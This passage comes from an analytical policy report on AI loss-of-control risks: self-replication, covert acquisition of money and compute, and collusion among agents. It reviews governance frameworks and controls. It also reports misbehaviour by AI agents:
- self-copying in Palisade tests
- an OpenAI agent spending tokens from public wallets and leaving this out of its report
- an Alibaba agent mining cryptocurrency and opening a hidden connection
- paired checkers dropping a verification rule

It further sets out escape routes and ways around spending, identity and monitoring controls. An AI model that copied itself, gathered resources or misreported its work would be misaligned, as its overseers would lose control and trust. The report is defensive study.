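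California's SB 53 does not use the word "replication", but its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Large developers must explain how they assess that risk and how they protect unreleased weights, and the state can enforce both duties. However, the definition covers only potentially catastrophic harm, and developers have to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. If an agent copied its weights to a server abroad, the developer would not have that reporting duty until the copy injured or killed someone.

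The Berkeley profile lists "self-proliferation" among the risks of losing control. According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), it recommends treating an agent as untrusted, with strict sandboxing and containment, if its reasoning is not transparent enough. It also recommends an automatic shutdown if an agent reaches systems or data outside its authorised scope. This concrete trigger could stop the agent before it copies itself. Stanford Law School's criticism still applies, because the shutdown might stop the original agent and leave a copy running.

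The table rates each document separately on the four kinds of escape. A dash means that it has no specific provision.

| Document | Taking the weights | Leaving without them | Unapproved internal copy | Open-weight replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US key practices | Named, controlled | Controlled on the operator's own network | Named, controlled | – |
| EU Code | Named, controlled, triggered (report only) | – | Controlled if the sandbox holds | – |
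| SB 53, for catastrophic risks | Named, assessed, enforced | Named, as evading control | Named, assessed, enforced | Named, as evading control |
| Berkeley profile | Named, controlled, triggered | Named, controlled, triggered | Named, controlled, triggered | Named |

The Berkeley row looks the strongest, but the profile binds nobody, and its controls work only on systems that the organisation itself runs.

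### How the companies stopped using replication as a threshold

The leading developers once treated replication as a warning sign that called for stronger safeguards, but they have since given it lower priority or removed it from their lists.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a threshold for autonomous replication. In October 2024 the company replaced it with a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing but not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July 2026, has no replication threshold. Its four thresholds cover two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

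OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, but lists autonomous replication as a "research category". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines research categories as areas that could pose severe risks but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. A model's ability to replicate therefore does not by itself delay a release. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could rent hardware and run more copies of itself on it, but the February 2025 revision removed that threshold.

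OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet SB 53 and the EU Code. It sorts loss-of-control risks into three tiers. A model in the highest tier can avoid detection during long plans and "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". That description would fit an agent copying itself, although none of the tiers mentions replication. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except for the risks of AI self-improvement, so they are a weak basis for deciding when to act.

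There is a reasonable argument for these changes. Copying is dangerous mainly because of what the copies do next, and a developer with limited staff may learn more by testing for hacking or sabotage. Anthropic's stated reason was that replication, at the level it first had in mind, did not justify its stronger safeguards. But the timing looks poor. Anthropic removed the checkpoint in February 2026, the same month it released Claude Opus 4.6, which later succeeded in 81% of Palisade's runs. By then, the policy no longer had a checkpoint for that result to trigger.

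OpenAI's position may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework to the company's new model.

### Does weight security already solve the problem?

A developer may already guard its weights against foreign spies, and defenses good enough to stop a spy will generally also stop an agent that tries to take the weights. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights and requires more than one person to approve access. Anthropic described similar plans in 2024, along with physical security keys for staff and decoy weight files to detect intruders. All of these measures work without the model's cooperation.

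One weakness of security standards is that they often concentrate on outsiders. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3, its main security standard, has to stop. It reasoned that the standard addressed the risk from weapons, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed that risk. An agent that writes and runs code for the company is in much the same position as those employees, but there may be thousands of such agents. Anthropic's current policy recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders with the highest level of access once models can automate AI research, but the company does not promise to meet this recommendation alone.

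Strong security for model weights does not prevent the other three kinds of escape. Anthropic acknowledged part of this in the same 2025 change, when it wrote that the threats from AI able to automate research generally involve sabotage inside the company and do not depend on stolen weights.

### An agent that leaves without its weights

Suppose the hotel's agent copies its scaffolding, its memory and its key to the model onto a cheap rented server because the supplier's server keeps crashing and bookings are failing. The developer still receives requests with a valid key, and the supplier's logs cover only its own server. The hotel may eventually notice a larger bill or a duplicate delivery of towels.

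Someone who knew this copy existed could stop it by cancelling its key, unless it had found another. Stray credentials are not hard to find, since the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion collected those of 14 users from a single public dataset. The copy could also switch to an open-weight model with the same memory and instructions, and would then have no key to cancel.

The EU's five-day deadline would not apply, because no model weights moved. Under the October definition this would probably be a control incident, but the hotel has no duty to report one. The most useful controls are ordinary ones, such as keys that expire quickly or work only from the supplier's own servers. The Australian guidance recommends short-lived credentials for cyber tests, and they are just as necessary for a booking agent.

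The inference provider, the service that hosts the model and answers the requests, is best placed to notice because it could see one key in use from two places at once. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require inference providers, developers, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. But securing a system is not the same as checking whether an approved agent is making the calls, and none of the documents in the table requires that check.

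### An open-weight model that has no owner to secure it

In some of Palisade's runs, the agent worked out, unprompted, that the same model was available on Hugging Face and downloaded the weights from there instead of copying them from its own machine. A rule on weight theft would not cover that step, because nothing was stolen.

The model's developer can do little after release, because it cannot withdraw a file that thousands of people have saved. It can train the model to refuse before release, and Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the first-stage requests in Palisade's tests. But rewording the task as a hacking contest or a safety test could get around these refusals, and anyone with the weights can train them away.

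Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4 in Palisade's test and runs on a single chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour. A model that small may fall below both the EU's and California's computing thresholds. Even if it exceeded them, an assessment before release would not help anyone find copies the model later made of itself.

This leaves the people who own the computers to respond. A company whose server an agent breaks into may have duties under general cybersecurity law, and a business that rents out chips could look for customers who are not people. The documents rated here give neither any instructions about replicating agents, so both would have to treat a copy as ordinary malware. That is a sensible start, since large transfers and unusual chip use are visible. But AI companies move large models between servers all day, and Palisade's agents used several transfer methods, so a simple alarm would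 either miss copies or go off constantly. Shutting down copies that are already running is harder still, and a later section covers it.

### A copy that never leaves the building

Hosting is easiest for an agent inside a leading AI company, because the chips, weights and software are already there. In February and March 2026, METR studied whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored those models.

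METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust, so a determined effort to find and stop one would probably have worked. METR expected this to change substantially within months. METR discloses that any participating company could have withdrawn without public notice, and that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were not central to its findings. If this biased the report, it probably made the companies look safer.

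That summer, after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI needed ten days to find the last version of the models it was trying to shut down, even though its own staff had approved those runs. A copy that an agent had started and disguised as routine work would be harder to find, so it could go on running for longer.

Network controls do not help here, because nothing crosses the network boundary. A company needs a complete list of approved runs and a way to compare it with what its chips are running. Practice 1.4 warns about unmonitored inference, which implies something like this, but it does not recommend such a list. Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" system that would log all critical development work and use AI to look for problems, including suspicious behaviour by AI systems. It describes goals of this kind as public targets, not hard commitments. In November, OpenAI announced Control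 Room, a tool to track and stop AI workloads, on its *Safety* news page.

More binding law covers this case than the previous two because SB 53 has rules on internal use. Those rules require the developer to assess possible risks, but not to report actual events. A developer that found an unapproved copy among its own jobs and deleted it before it did any damage would probably not have to tell California. The EU Code's deadlines would probably not apply either if there was no exfiltration or other serious harm.

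## Long-term acquisition of money, computing power and access

An escaped copy on a rented server needs an income, since even renting a chip for the small open-weight model in Palisade's tests costs $24 to $48 a day. An agent that stays where it is can gather resources more easily, because it starts with its operator's money, passwords and servers.

### When an agent has more than its task needs

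The hotel's agent might move €260 to a prepaid account, which is clearly more than it needs to book laundry, but other cases are harder to classify.

When a client tells a trading agent to make a profit, the task has no upper limit, so no amount of profit exceeds what the task needs. Money in the client's account is the result the client asked for. It becomes the agent's own resource if the agent moves it where the client cannot reach it, or spends it on something else, such as servers for more copies of itself. If the agent reinvests every gain and trades ever larger sums, the client may welcome this or object to it, and only a stated limit on the size of the agent's positions would show whether it had gone too far.

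An agent can also accumulate access by keeping credentials after the job that required them. Suppose the hotel's agent receives a supplier's password for one job on Monday and saves it to memory in case it is useful later. The agent has permission to use the password and breaks no rule by saving it, but by Tuesday it has access that it no longer needs. After a year of such jobs, it might hold forty passwords. *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, recommends that organisations treat a gradual build-up of credentials as a warning sign even if no single action has set off an alert.

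The third case is an agent that rents ten servers to finish a report faster. If the report is due at noon and the agent releases the servers afterwards, it used what the task needed. If there was no deadline, its operator might have preferred to wait and save the money. If the agent keeps the servers running for the next job, it has acquired them. Whether a task needs the servers therefore depends on its deadline and budget, and if the operator has set neither, reasonable people could classify the same rental differently.

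An incident at OpenAI shows that need is not a sufficient test. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on 26 June 2026, a research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and had to pay fees on a test network. It had no funded wallet and no permission to spend tokens. After failing to get free tokens, it wrote a script that checked 362 wallets whose recovery phrases, which work like passwords, were public. It found one with enough tokens, considered whether it was allowed to use them, and decided it was because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It finished the job and left the spending out of its report. OpenAI found out 91 days later, when it audited old runs.

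The agent took no more than the task needed, so its action would pass a test based on need alone. The definition must also treat an acquisition as improper when the agent has no permission from anyone entitled to grant it. Even then, the loss was so small that a company might not count the action as "significant" under the October definition of a control incident.

### Small purchases that add up

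Many spending controls check one payment at a time. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys office supplies. Company policy requires approval for any purchase over $100 and caps total spending at $250 a day. The agent makes three $90 purchases in one day. None of them needs approval, but together they total $270 and exceed the daily cap, which a check on a single purchase cannot detect.

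Without the daily cap, the agent could make six such purchases a day, spending $540 daily and $32,400 over 60 days, without asking for approval. A more accurate check would not prevent this, because each $90 purchase is below the $100 limit and the check does not receive the total.

A check can also come too early. In another example from Kurady and colleagues, an insurer must refer any account with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The account passes the check with losses of $210,000. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, and nobody checks the new total of $285,000. The same thing could happen to the hotel if its software approved a laundry order at €1,740 and the agent added extra services afterwards. *SoK* (2026), a review of blockchain payments between agents, describes the same weakness in payment authorisation. A series of valid transactions can exceed what the user intended,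 depending on how the agent repeats, splits or times them.

The obvious remedy is to keep a running total, and the technology exists. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, tracks rolling daily, weekly and monthly budgets, including payments the agent has reserved but not yet made. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a system for controlling what a company's staff spend on AI models. It can send a warning at 90% of a monthly allowance and block further requests at 100%. Its designers switched new caps on by default because nobody notices when someone forgets to enable one.

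How well a running total works depends on how often it resets and how the limits combine. A $250 daily cap leaves room for two $90 purchases a day, so the patient agent still spends $10,800 in 60 days. A single budget for the whole job would stop it sooner, but a purchasing agent's job may never end. Under AESP's rules for combining limits, a payment goes through if any one of the agent's policies allows it. This lets an operator add a separate emergency budget, for instance, but adding a policy can never restrict the agent further.

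Budgets also don't cover what the agent gathers without spending, such as saved passwords, free accounts and money it has earned. To control these, an operator needs an inventory of what the agent holds and a way to make items expire. Mallah proposes that an agent's permissions lapse unless someone renews them, which would have removed the hotel agent's forty passwords even if no one had suspected a problem.

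### When copies can pay for more copies

Slow accumulation becomes more serious if an agent can spend the surplus on copies of itself. A simple model shows what this depends on. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose each copy earns *r* dollars a day and costs *c* dollars a day to run. Setting up a new copy costs *k* dollars, and somebody shuts down a share *s* of the copies every day. If the copies spend their whole surplus on new copies, the daily growth rate is

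(r − c)/k − s

so their number grows when (r − c)/k is greater than *s*. With r = $30, c = $20 and k = $100, each copy has $10 left over every day, enough for a tenth of a new copy. The population therefore grows by 10% a day before shutdowns. The table starts with 100 copies and compares two shutdown rates.

| | s = 5% | s = 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Net daily change | +5% | −2% |
| Copies after 30 days | 432 | 55 |
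| Copies after 60 days | 1,868 | 30 |

If defenders shut down 12% of the copies each day, the population shrinks even though they miss the other 88%. But the result is very sensitive to how much each copy earns and costs. If each copy earned $32 a day instead of $30, the population would hold steady at the higher shutdown rate. If each copy cost $24 a day, the bottom of the range for Palisade's chip, growth before shutdowns would fall to 6%, just above the lower shutdown rate. At $48 a day, every copy would lose money.

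The model leaves out several things, most of which would slow growth. Earnings per copy would probably fall as more copies competed for the same work. Defenders who found one copy could use it to find others, which would raise *s* over time. But the surviving copies might be the ones best at hiding.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the same two conditions in a more general form. An agent can support itself when its expected revenue covers its costs, including those of running the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. A line of copies persists when new copies start faster than old ones are taken down. The paper treats these as separate stages because an agent with plenty of money but only one server stops when the host switches that server off.

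Stealing computing power changes the model more than any plausible increase in earnings. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a worm that runs its open-weight models on the machines it has broken into, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing extra. With *c* and *k* near zero, the copies need no income. Their growth then depends on how quickly they can find suitable machines to break into, the bottleneck described in the previous section.

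### What agents have earned so far

Researchers were worrying about self-supporting agents before agents could run a shop. METR set out its rogue replication threat model in 2024, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites METR's work in arguing that copies that spread by themselves could put AI beyond human control. It also compares GPT-5's time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes with an estimated requirement of weeks. Horizons have become much longer since then, but a long horizon on software tasks does not show that an agent can make money.

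Experiments in which agents run businesses test that more directly. In 2025, in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month with instructions to make a profit. Anthropic reported that it failed but came close to succeeding. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, had agents running seven real vending machines by August of that year, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and people at Andon Labs could do the physical work for a fee.

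Andon Labs later gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also got schedules wrong and placed large orders for things the shop did not need, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. *When an AI agent opens a new store* reported early revenue of $2,000. One founder, Axel Backlund, said Luna could do each task needed to run a shop but perhaps lacked the strategy to make it profitable.

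Simulated businesses are easier to compare. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes another Andon Labs test, in which each agent runs a vending business for a simulated year and deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, far more than the top models made. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, in an August 2026 version where agents had to compete for customers. Because of that competition, this balance is not directly comparable with the $63,000 estimate.

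An agent also has to avoid losing the money it earns. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models small budgets in USDC, a digital currency worth one dollar per token, and had them buy data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Three of the newest models, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, passed 79 of 80 payment tasks without a payment or budget error. Other models were easy to cheat, and when a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

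The benchmark's cost figures matter just as much for the growth model. On the research questions, Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of less than one cent on data and $2.20 on running the model. A copy of that agent with an income of $30 a day could afford to answer about 13 such questions a day, so it would have to earn well over $2 from each. Far cheaper models made more mistakes. Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, whose payment and model gateway the test used, so they have an interest in the subject, but they published results that make many agents look unfit to hold money.

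The evidence that best matches the model's $30 a day is weaker. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post whose author reported that an agent wrote and published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is roughly $29 a day, but it is one person's account of a single week and measures revenue rather than profit.

### Mining on the company's own chips

In late 2025 a report circulated that an agent trained at Alibaba had started mining cryptocurrency. The original paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), supports the main claim. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the servers where the team was training its model, ROME. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker. When the alerts continued, the team compared their times with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running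 code.

An AI agent being trained on Alibaba's servers used some of its training chips to mine cryptocurrency. In another episode, it opened a hidden connection from the servers to an outside address, which could have let someone bypass the firewall's protection against incoming traffic. It was not prompted to do either, and neither helped with its assigned tasks.

The paper does not report any coins earned or identify who would have received them. The incident is therefore good evidence that an agent can divert computing power without instructions, but it does not show that an agent can fund itself. The team explains the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning, which may reinforce odd steps that an agent takes on the way to a result. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it against alternatives.

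Wiblin, discussing METR's study of internal agents in May 2026, suggests that an agent might seek more computing power because extra chips help with nearly any problem. Training rewards models for solving problems, or appearing to solve them, by any means available. Such an agent would gather resources to complete its assignment, as the OpenAI model did with its 362 wallets. The people in charge did not learn of this from the agent in either incident.

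### Rules on spending and access

The table rates the provisions most relevant to acquisition, and the last column applies each one to the agent that spends $32,400 in 60 days.

| Provision | Levels reached | Effect on six $90 purchases a day |
|---|---|---|
| US key practices: only necessary access, approved network destinations, unauthorised financial transactions as an example of an incident | Named, controlled | Blocks unapproved sellers but not repeated orders from approved ones |
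| Six agencies' guidance: only necessary access, no agent may change its own privileges, human approval for high-stakes actions | Named and controlled for access | None, because no single purchase is high-stakes |
| Singapore framework: limits on tools and data, human approval at significant checkpoints | Controlled | None, unless the deployer makes the running total a checkpoint |
| Berkeley profile: unauthorised resource acquisition, automatic shutdown outside authorised scope | Named, controlled, triggered | None, if the agent has permission to use the card |
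| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework: ability to acquire resources despite countermeasures | Named | None, because it describes what a model can do, not what an agent has bought |

The Berkeley profile describes this risk most directly. Openlayer's *Agentic AI Risk* (2026) summarises the profile's concern as agents that acquire computing power, data or access to other software without authorisation. But the profile's shutdown trigger responds only when an agent crosses a boundary, and an agent that patiently makes small, permitted purchases never does. Every control in the table has the same gap. Each works well against a single large or forbidden step, but a deployer that wants a limit on the total has to add one.

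A deployer could control total spending within any of the frameworks. For example, a hotel could make "every €1,000 of total spending" one of the checkpoints for human approval that MDDI describes. A competent finance department might do so without being told. But the frameworks don't call for this control, so a deployer can follow their advice on permissions and approvals carefully and still have no control over the total.

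The provisions in the table are not enforceable on their own, except for what a developer writes into a framework that SB 53 obliges it to follow. The EU Code obliges its signatories to assess loss of control, and an agent with a fund that its operator could not reach would be relevant to that assessment. SB 53 applies only to catastrophic risks, and $32,400 is far below its threshold. General law covers theft and fraud at any amount, but a prosecutor would struggle to show either because the purchaser used a card that its operator had given it. The operator would mostly have a contract dispute with its supplier.

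### Do identity checks catch an agent?

Banks in the United States and the European Union generally have to verify who their customers are and, if the customer is a company, identify the people who own or control it. Crypto exchanges have similar duties. Governments designed these rules to catch money launderers and people under sanctions, and the rules work by connecting an account to a human being. Whether they would stop an AI agent depends on how the agent gets access to money.

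The easiest way for an agent to use an account is through a person who already has one. If a hotel's agent pays with the hotel's card, the bank has already checked the hotel and sees a known customer making a purchase. An agent could also pay a stranger to open an account for it. The stranger's passport would be genuine, so the identity check would succeed. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a site through which agents can already hire people for physical tasks.

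To run a company, an agent similarly needs a person to open the bank account, because it cannot present a passport or be the human owner that a bank needs to identify. The agent can then run the business from day to day, as Luna does openly in San Francisco. A shell company with a paid nominee would be harder to spot, although banks have long experience of nominees and catch some of them.

An AI agent can hold a cryptocurrency wallet without any human involvement. Whoever has the wallet's cryptographic key controls the money, and if the agent creates the wallet itself, there is no company to ask for identification. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* argues that access to cryptocurrency should count as a dangerous capability, partly because it is a step towards acquiring computing power and so towards self-replication.

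An agent may never have to change its cryptocurrency into ordinary money, the step at which exchanges are usually expected to identify criminals. It needs model access and servers, and Qu and colleagues list services that sell both for cryptocurrency. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) describes how quickly this market is growing, with Coinbase, Google and Visa among the backers of x402, a protocol that lets software pay for individual web requests. Some digital currencies are centrally controlled, however. Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze tokens at a particular address, so an agent that holds USDC can lose the use of it if someone identifies its wallet.

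Cloud providers could also check who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Such a check would raise *k*, the cost of setting up a new copy, because each copy might need a new human accomplice. It would not stop an agent from using its operator's existing cloud account or stolen machines.

Identity rules are still useful after the fact, because they give investigators a person to question. To notice an agent while it is operating, a bank or cloud provider would have to look at behaviour, such as small payments made from one account at every hour of the night. Banks already monitor for suspicious patterns, but paying ordinary suppliers $540 a day would not look suspicious. Mallah wants the US Treasury and FinCEN, its anti-money-laundering unit, to confirm that payments made through agents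 must meet the same compliance requirements as payments made by people. That would settle who is responsible for agents' payments, but banks would still need a way to identify them.

### Could such an agent earn its keep?

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt the growth model's self-funding population of agents. Agents have run shops badly and done far worse than a skilled human in simulations. Qu and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to an acceptable standard. Even if agents improve, anyone can legally use the same models, and this competition would push the price of routine work down towards the cost of doing it. A fugitive copy has higher costs than its legal competitors because it must hide, replace closed accounts and perhaps pay accomplices. Freelance sites, banks and card companies close suspicious accounts every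 day, and each closure works like an increase in *s*.

Qu and colleagues reply that an agent need not be good at everything or profitable all the time. One narrow trade that pays occasionally could be enough, and running costs are falling. They also argue that cloud providers, platforms and governments can affect how common such agents become but cannot rule them out. This is probably true, but controls that only make such agents less common would still be worth having. In the growth model, the difference between 1,868 copies and 30 depends entirely on how effective the shutdowns are.

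A fugitive copy could more plausibly support itself through crime, where it would not have to outcompete legal businesses. Fraud can pay far better than writing blog posts, and using stolen computers would remove most of the copy's costs. Stopping it would then depend mostly on fraud controls, which have a mixed record against human criminals. Unlike those criminals, an agent can work without rest. But thousands of copies with the same model and habits, unlike the members of a gang, may be easy to recognise once somebody has caught one.

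On present evidence, the sceptics are right that no agent has shown it can cover its own costs for long, let alone finance a growing population of agents. But their argument does not apply to an agent that spends its operator's money. The office-supplies purchaser does not need to find customers, open an account or evade fraud checks, and probably only someone who adds up the receipts would notice the $32,400.

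## Collusion between agents

A company worried about an agent's small purchases could have a second agent check the receipts. But if the two agents learn to approve each other's work without looking, the company will be paying for the second agent while the purchases go unchecked.

Collusion means uninstructed coordination against the interests of operators or third parties, and several other things can look like it:

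- *Instructed teamwork*: the hotel's purchasing agent sends four sub-agents out for quotes and combines their answers. They coordinate because the supplier designed them to, and nobody loses.
- *Miscoordination*: two of the sub-agents each book a laundry because neither knows what the other has done. The hotel loses money, but through a lack of coordination.
- *Cascading error*: one sub-agent misreads a quote of €1,740 as €1,470, and the others plan around the wrong figure.
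- *Parallel behaviour*: two laundries' agents both charge cost plus 50%, perhaps because they run on the same model. Customers may pay too much, but neither agent is responding to the other.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), the usual starting point for work on this subject, distinguishes three kinds of failure: miscoordination, where agents with a common goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should not. It also lists seven risk factors, such as unequal information and network effects, which can spread errors. The taxonomy does not measure how often these failures happen.

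The definition is easy to apply when agents exchange messages. Suppose a company lets two copies of one model share notes. The copies are working as a team if the notes contain tips on the task, but despite their identical weights, they are colluding if the notes explain how to get past a test the company has set, because the company was relying on them to work separately. OpenAI's agents did this on the message board they used in the Hugging Face intrusion, which Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes as unsanctioned.

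Suppose the agents belong to two rival laundries. They may arrange to share a delivery van, which would probably please both owners. If they agree not to undercut each other, the hotel pays more, so they are colluding even though both owners profit. If the owners told them to make that agreement, the case is misuse, an ordinary cartel that uses software.

Pricing agents that never exchange a message are the difficult case.

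### A price that nobody agreed on

Two shops sell the same lamp, which costs each of them $10. Competition has kept the price at $11. Each shop now has an agent set its price, tells it to maximise profit, and gives it no way to contact the other shop. Customers buy 1,000 lamps a week at any price up to $15. They split evenly between the shops if the prices match, and otherwise all buy from the cheaper one.

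After a few months, both agents charge $15, and each has followed its own instructions. Buyers pay $4,000 a week more than before (1,000 × ($15 − $11)), and each shop's weekly profit rises from $500 to $2,500.

Either agent could cut its price to $14, sell all 1,000 lamps and earn $4,000 that week, $1,500 more than at $15. But if the other agent then went back to $11, and the first had to follow, each would earn $500 a week from then on. The $2,000 lost in the first week of the price war would outweigh the gain. An agent that expects this response, and gives weight to later weeks, leaves its price at $15.

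Two agents that each added 50% to cost would also charge $15, and the buyers would lose the same $4,000. Those agents would not be colluding, because neither would react if the other cut its price. The difference affects the remedy, because a third shop could undercut the cost-plus agents and take their customers, but it would have to survive a price war against agents that retaliate.

### Do pricing agents collude or just overcharge?

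*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which agents built on language models reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small differences in the prompt could change the prices substantially. The experimenters read the agents' written plans, reran the market from chosen points, and concluded that the agents avoided price cuts partly because they anticipated retaliation.

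An agent's plan to retaliate is weak evidence that it would. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly whether agents retaliate. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared its rival's response with what the rival did in the original. If both agents charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, the other matches the cut in full by also dropping to 1.63. Even without collusion, a seller interested only in its current profit would match 29% to 44% of a cut. Tran and Yu therefore counted an agent as punishing its rival only if it responded more strongly than that and the cut did not pay.

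Of the nine pricing models that they prompted but did not train, only GPT-5.2 met this standard, reaching cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never waged one. Several set high prices because they followed rules that ignored the market, as the cost-plus lamp sellers do.

A small model's pricing strategy depended on the opponent it was trained against. Against copies of itself, it learned a fixed markup and ignored its rival. Against an opponent that always copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high but never to punish price cuts. Against an opponent that undercut it, it learned to match price cuts. The last two versions earned the same profits when paired with copies of themselves, and someone looking only at prices would have put them in the same category. But only the version that matched cuts could enforce the high price,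 and it did so in only four of nine training runs.

The findings come from small models in simple markets, so they may not hold for the strongest agents. They do show that a high price alone is poor evidence of collusion.

Other experiments suggest that the number of sellers and the mix of pricing software affect how likely high prices are. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that agents that gave weight to future profits charged 22% above the competitive price when there were two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Prices stayed near the competitive level when a language-model agent competed with an older kind of pricing algorithm that learns by trial and error. Collusion is therefore a risk in a town where two laundries use the same pricing product, while a market with many sellers and varied software may be fairly safe.

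Ordinary commercial tuning could also make the problem worse. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents whose prompts were repeatedly rewritten by a program based on results. Their high prices became more stable and carried over to markets with different demand. The improved prompts included advice to keep steady discounts relative to the other seller and avoid ties. A shop that tuned its agent for profit this way might never notice that it had also tuned it to cooperate with its competitor.

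There is some evidence from a real market, though it concerns older software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a study of German petrol stations. After stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by roughly 36% in areas with two or three competitors, although the algorithms had no way to communicate.

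### Agents that stop checking each other

Collusion can also develop between agents that work for the same company. Shi and colleagues (2026) built a game to study this, and *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains why agents in the game go wrong.

Two agents work together for ten rounds. In each round, each agent completes a task and then checks the other's work. An agent may accept the work only after reading the other's complete log. But a log is typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and the agents can send each other only about 1,000, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject everything. After each round, the agents learn whether their verdicts were correct, and each correct verdict earns 10 points.

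Shi and colleagues tested ten models under a rule that agents must reject each other's work if its log is missing. The work was right about 87% of the time, so accepting it without the log earned an average of 8.7 points, while following the rule earned 1.3. No agent accepted work without the log in the first round, but over time the agents wrote themselves notes that loosened the rule. By the fourth round of one run, an agent had noted that it shouldn't automatically reject work when the log was missing, and it accepted the work. Across the ten models, agents came to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs.

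A company might try to solve this with a penalty for approving bad work. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 point for a wrong one, with an extra penalty λ for accepting work that turns out to be wrong. If the other agent is right with probability *p*, following the rule pays better only when

λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The penalty has to be above about 11 points at *p* = 0.87 and above 36 at *p* = 0.95, so it becomes harder to make agents check each other as they get better at their jobs.

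Luo and colleagues instead trained the model Qwen3.6-27B with rewards that depended on whether an agent had the evidence, not on whether its guess was right. The share of rounds in which both agents accepted unread work fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, with no detectable loss of skill at the tasks. The trained agents still accepted work as often as before when the full log did arrive. The result is promising, but only someone who can train the model can use the method, so it isn't available to a hotel that rents an agent.

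Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied what an operator can do once the habit has formed. Using a version of the same game, Cahyono saved 45 pairs of agents once they had twice accepted each other's work unread. Cahyono then resumed each pair under different conditions, for a total of 1,325 runs. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted work without the log.

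| What the operator did | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Stopped the reward and told the agents | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Imposed a penalty, with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Stopped the reward and wiped both agents' memories | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one of the agents did not work well either. While the reward continued, the newcomer followed the rule at first, but in most runs the pair was accepting unread work again within five rounds. The same usually happened when the newcomer was built on a different model. Letting the agents send complete logs worked immediately, without wiping anything. The agents then read the logs and accepted only two of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

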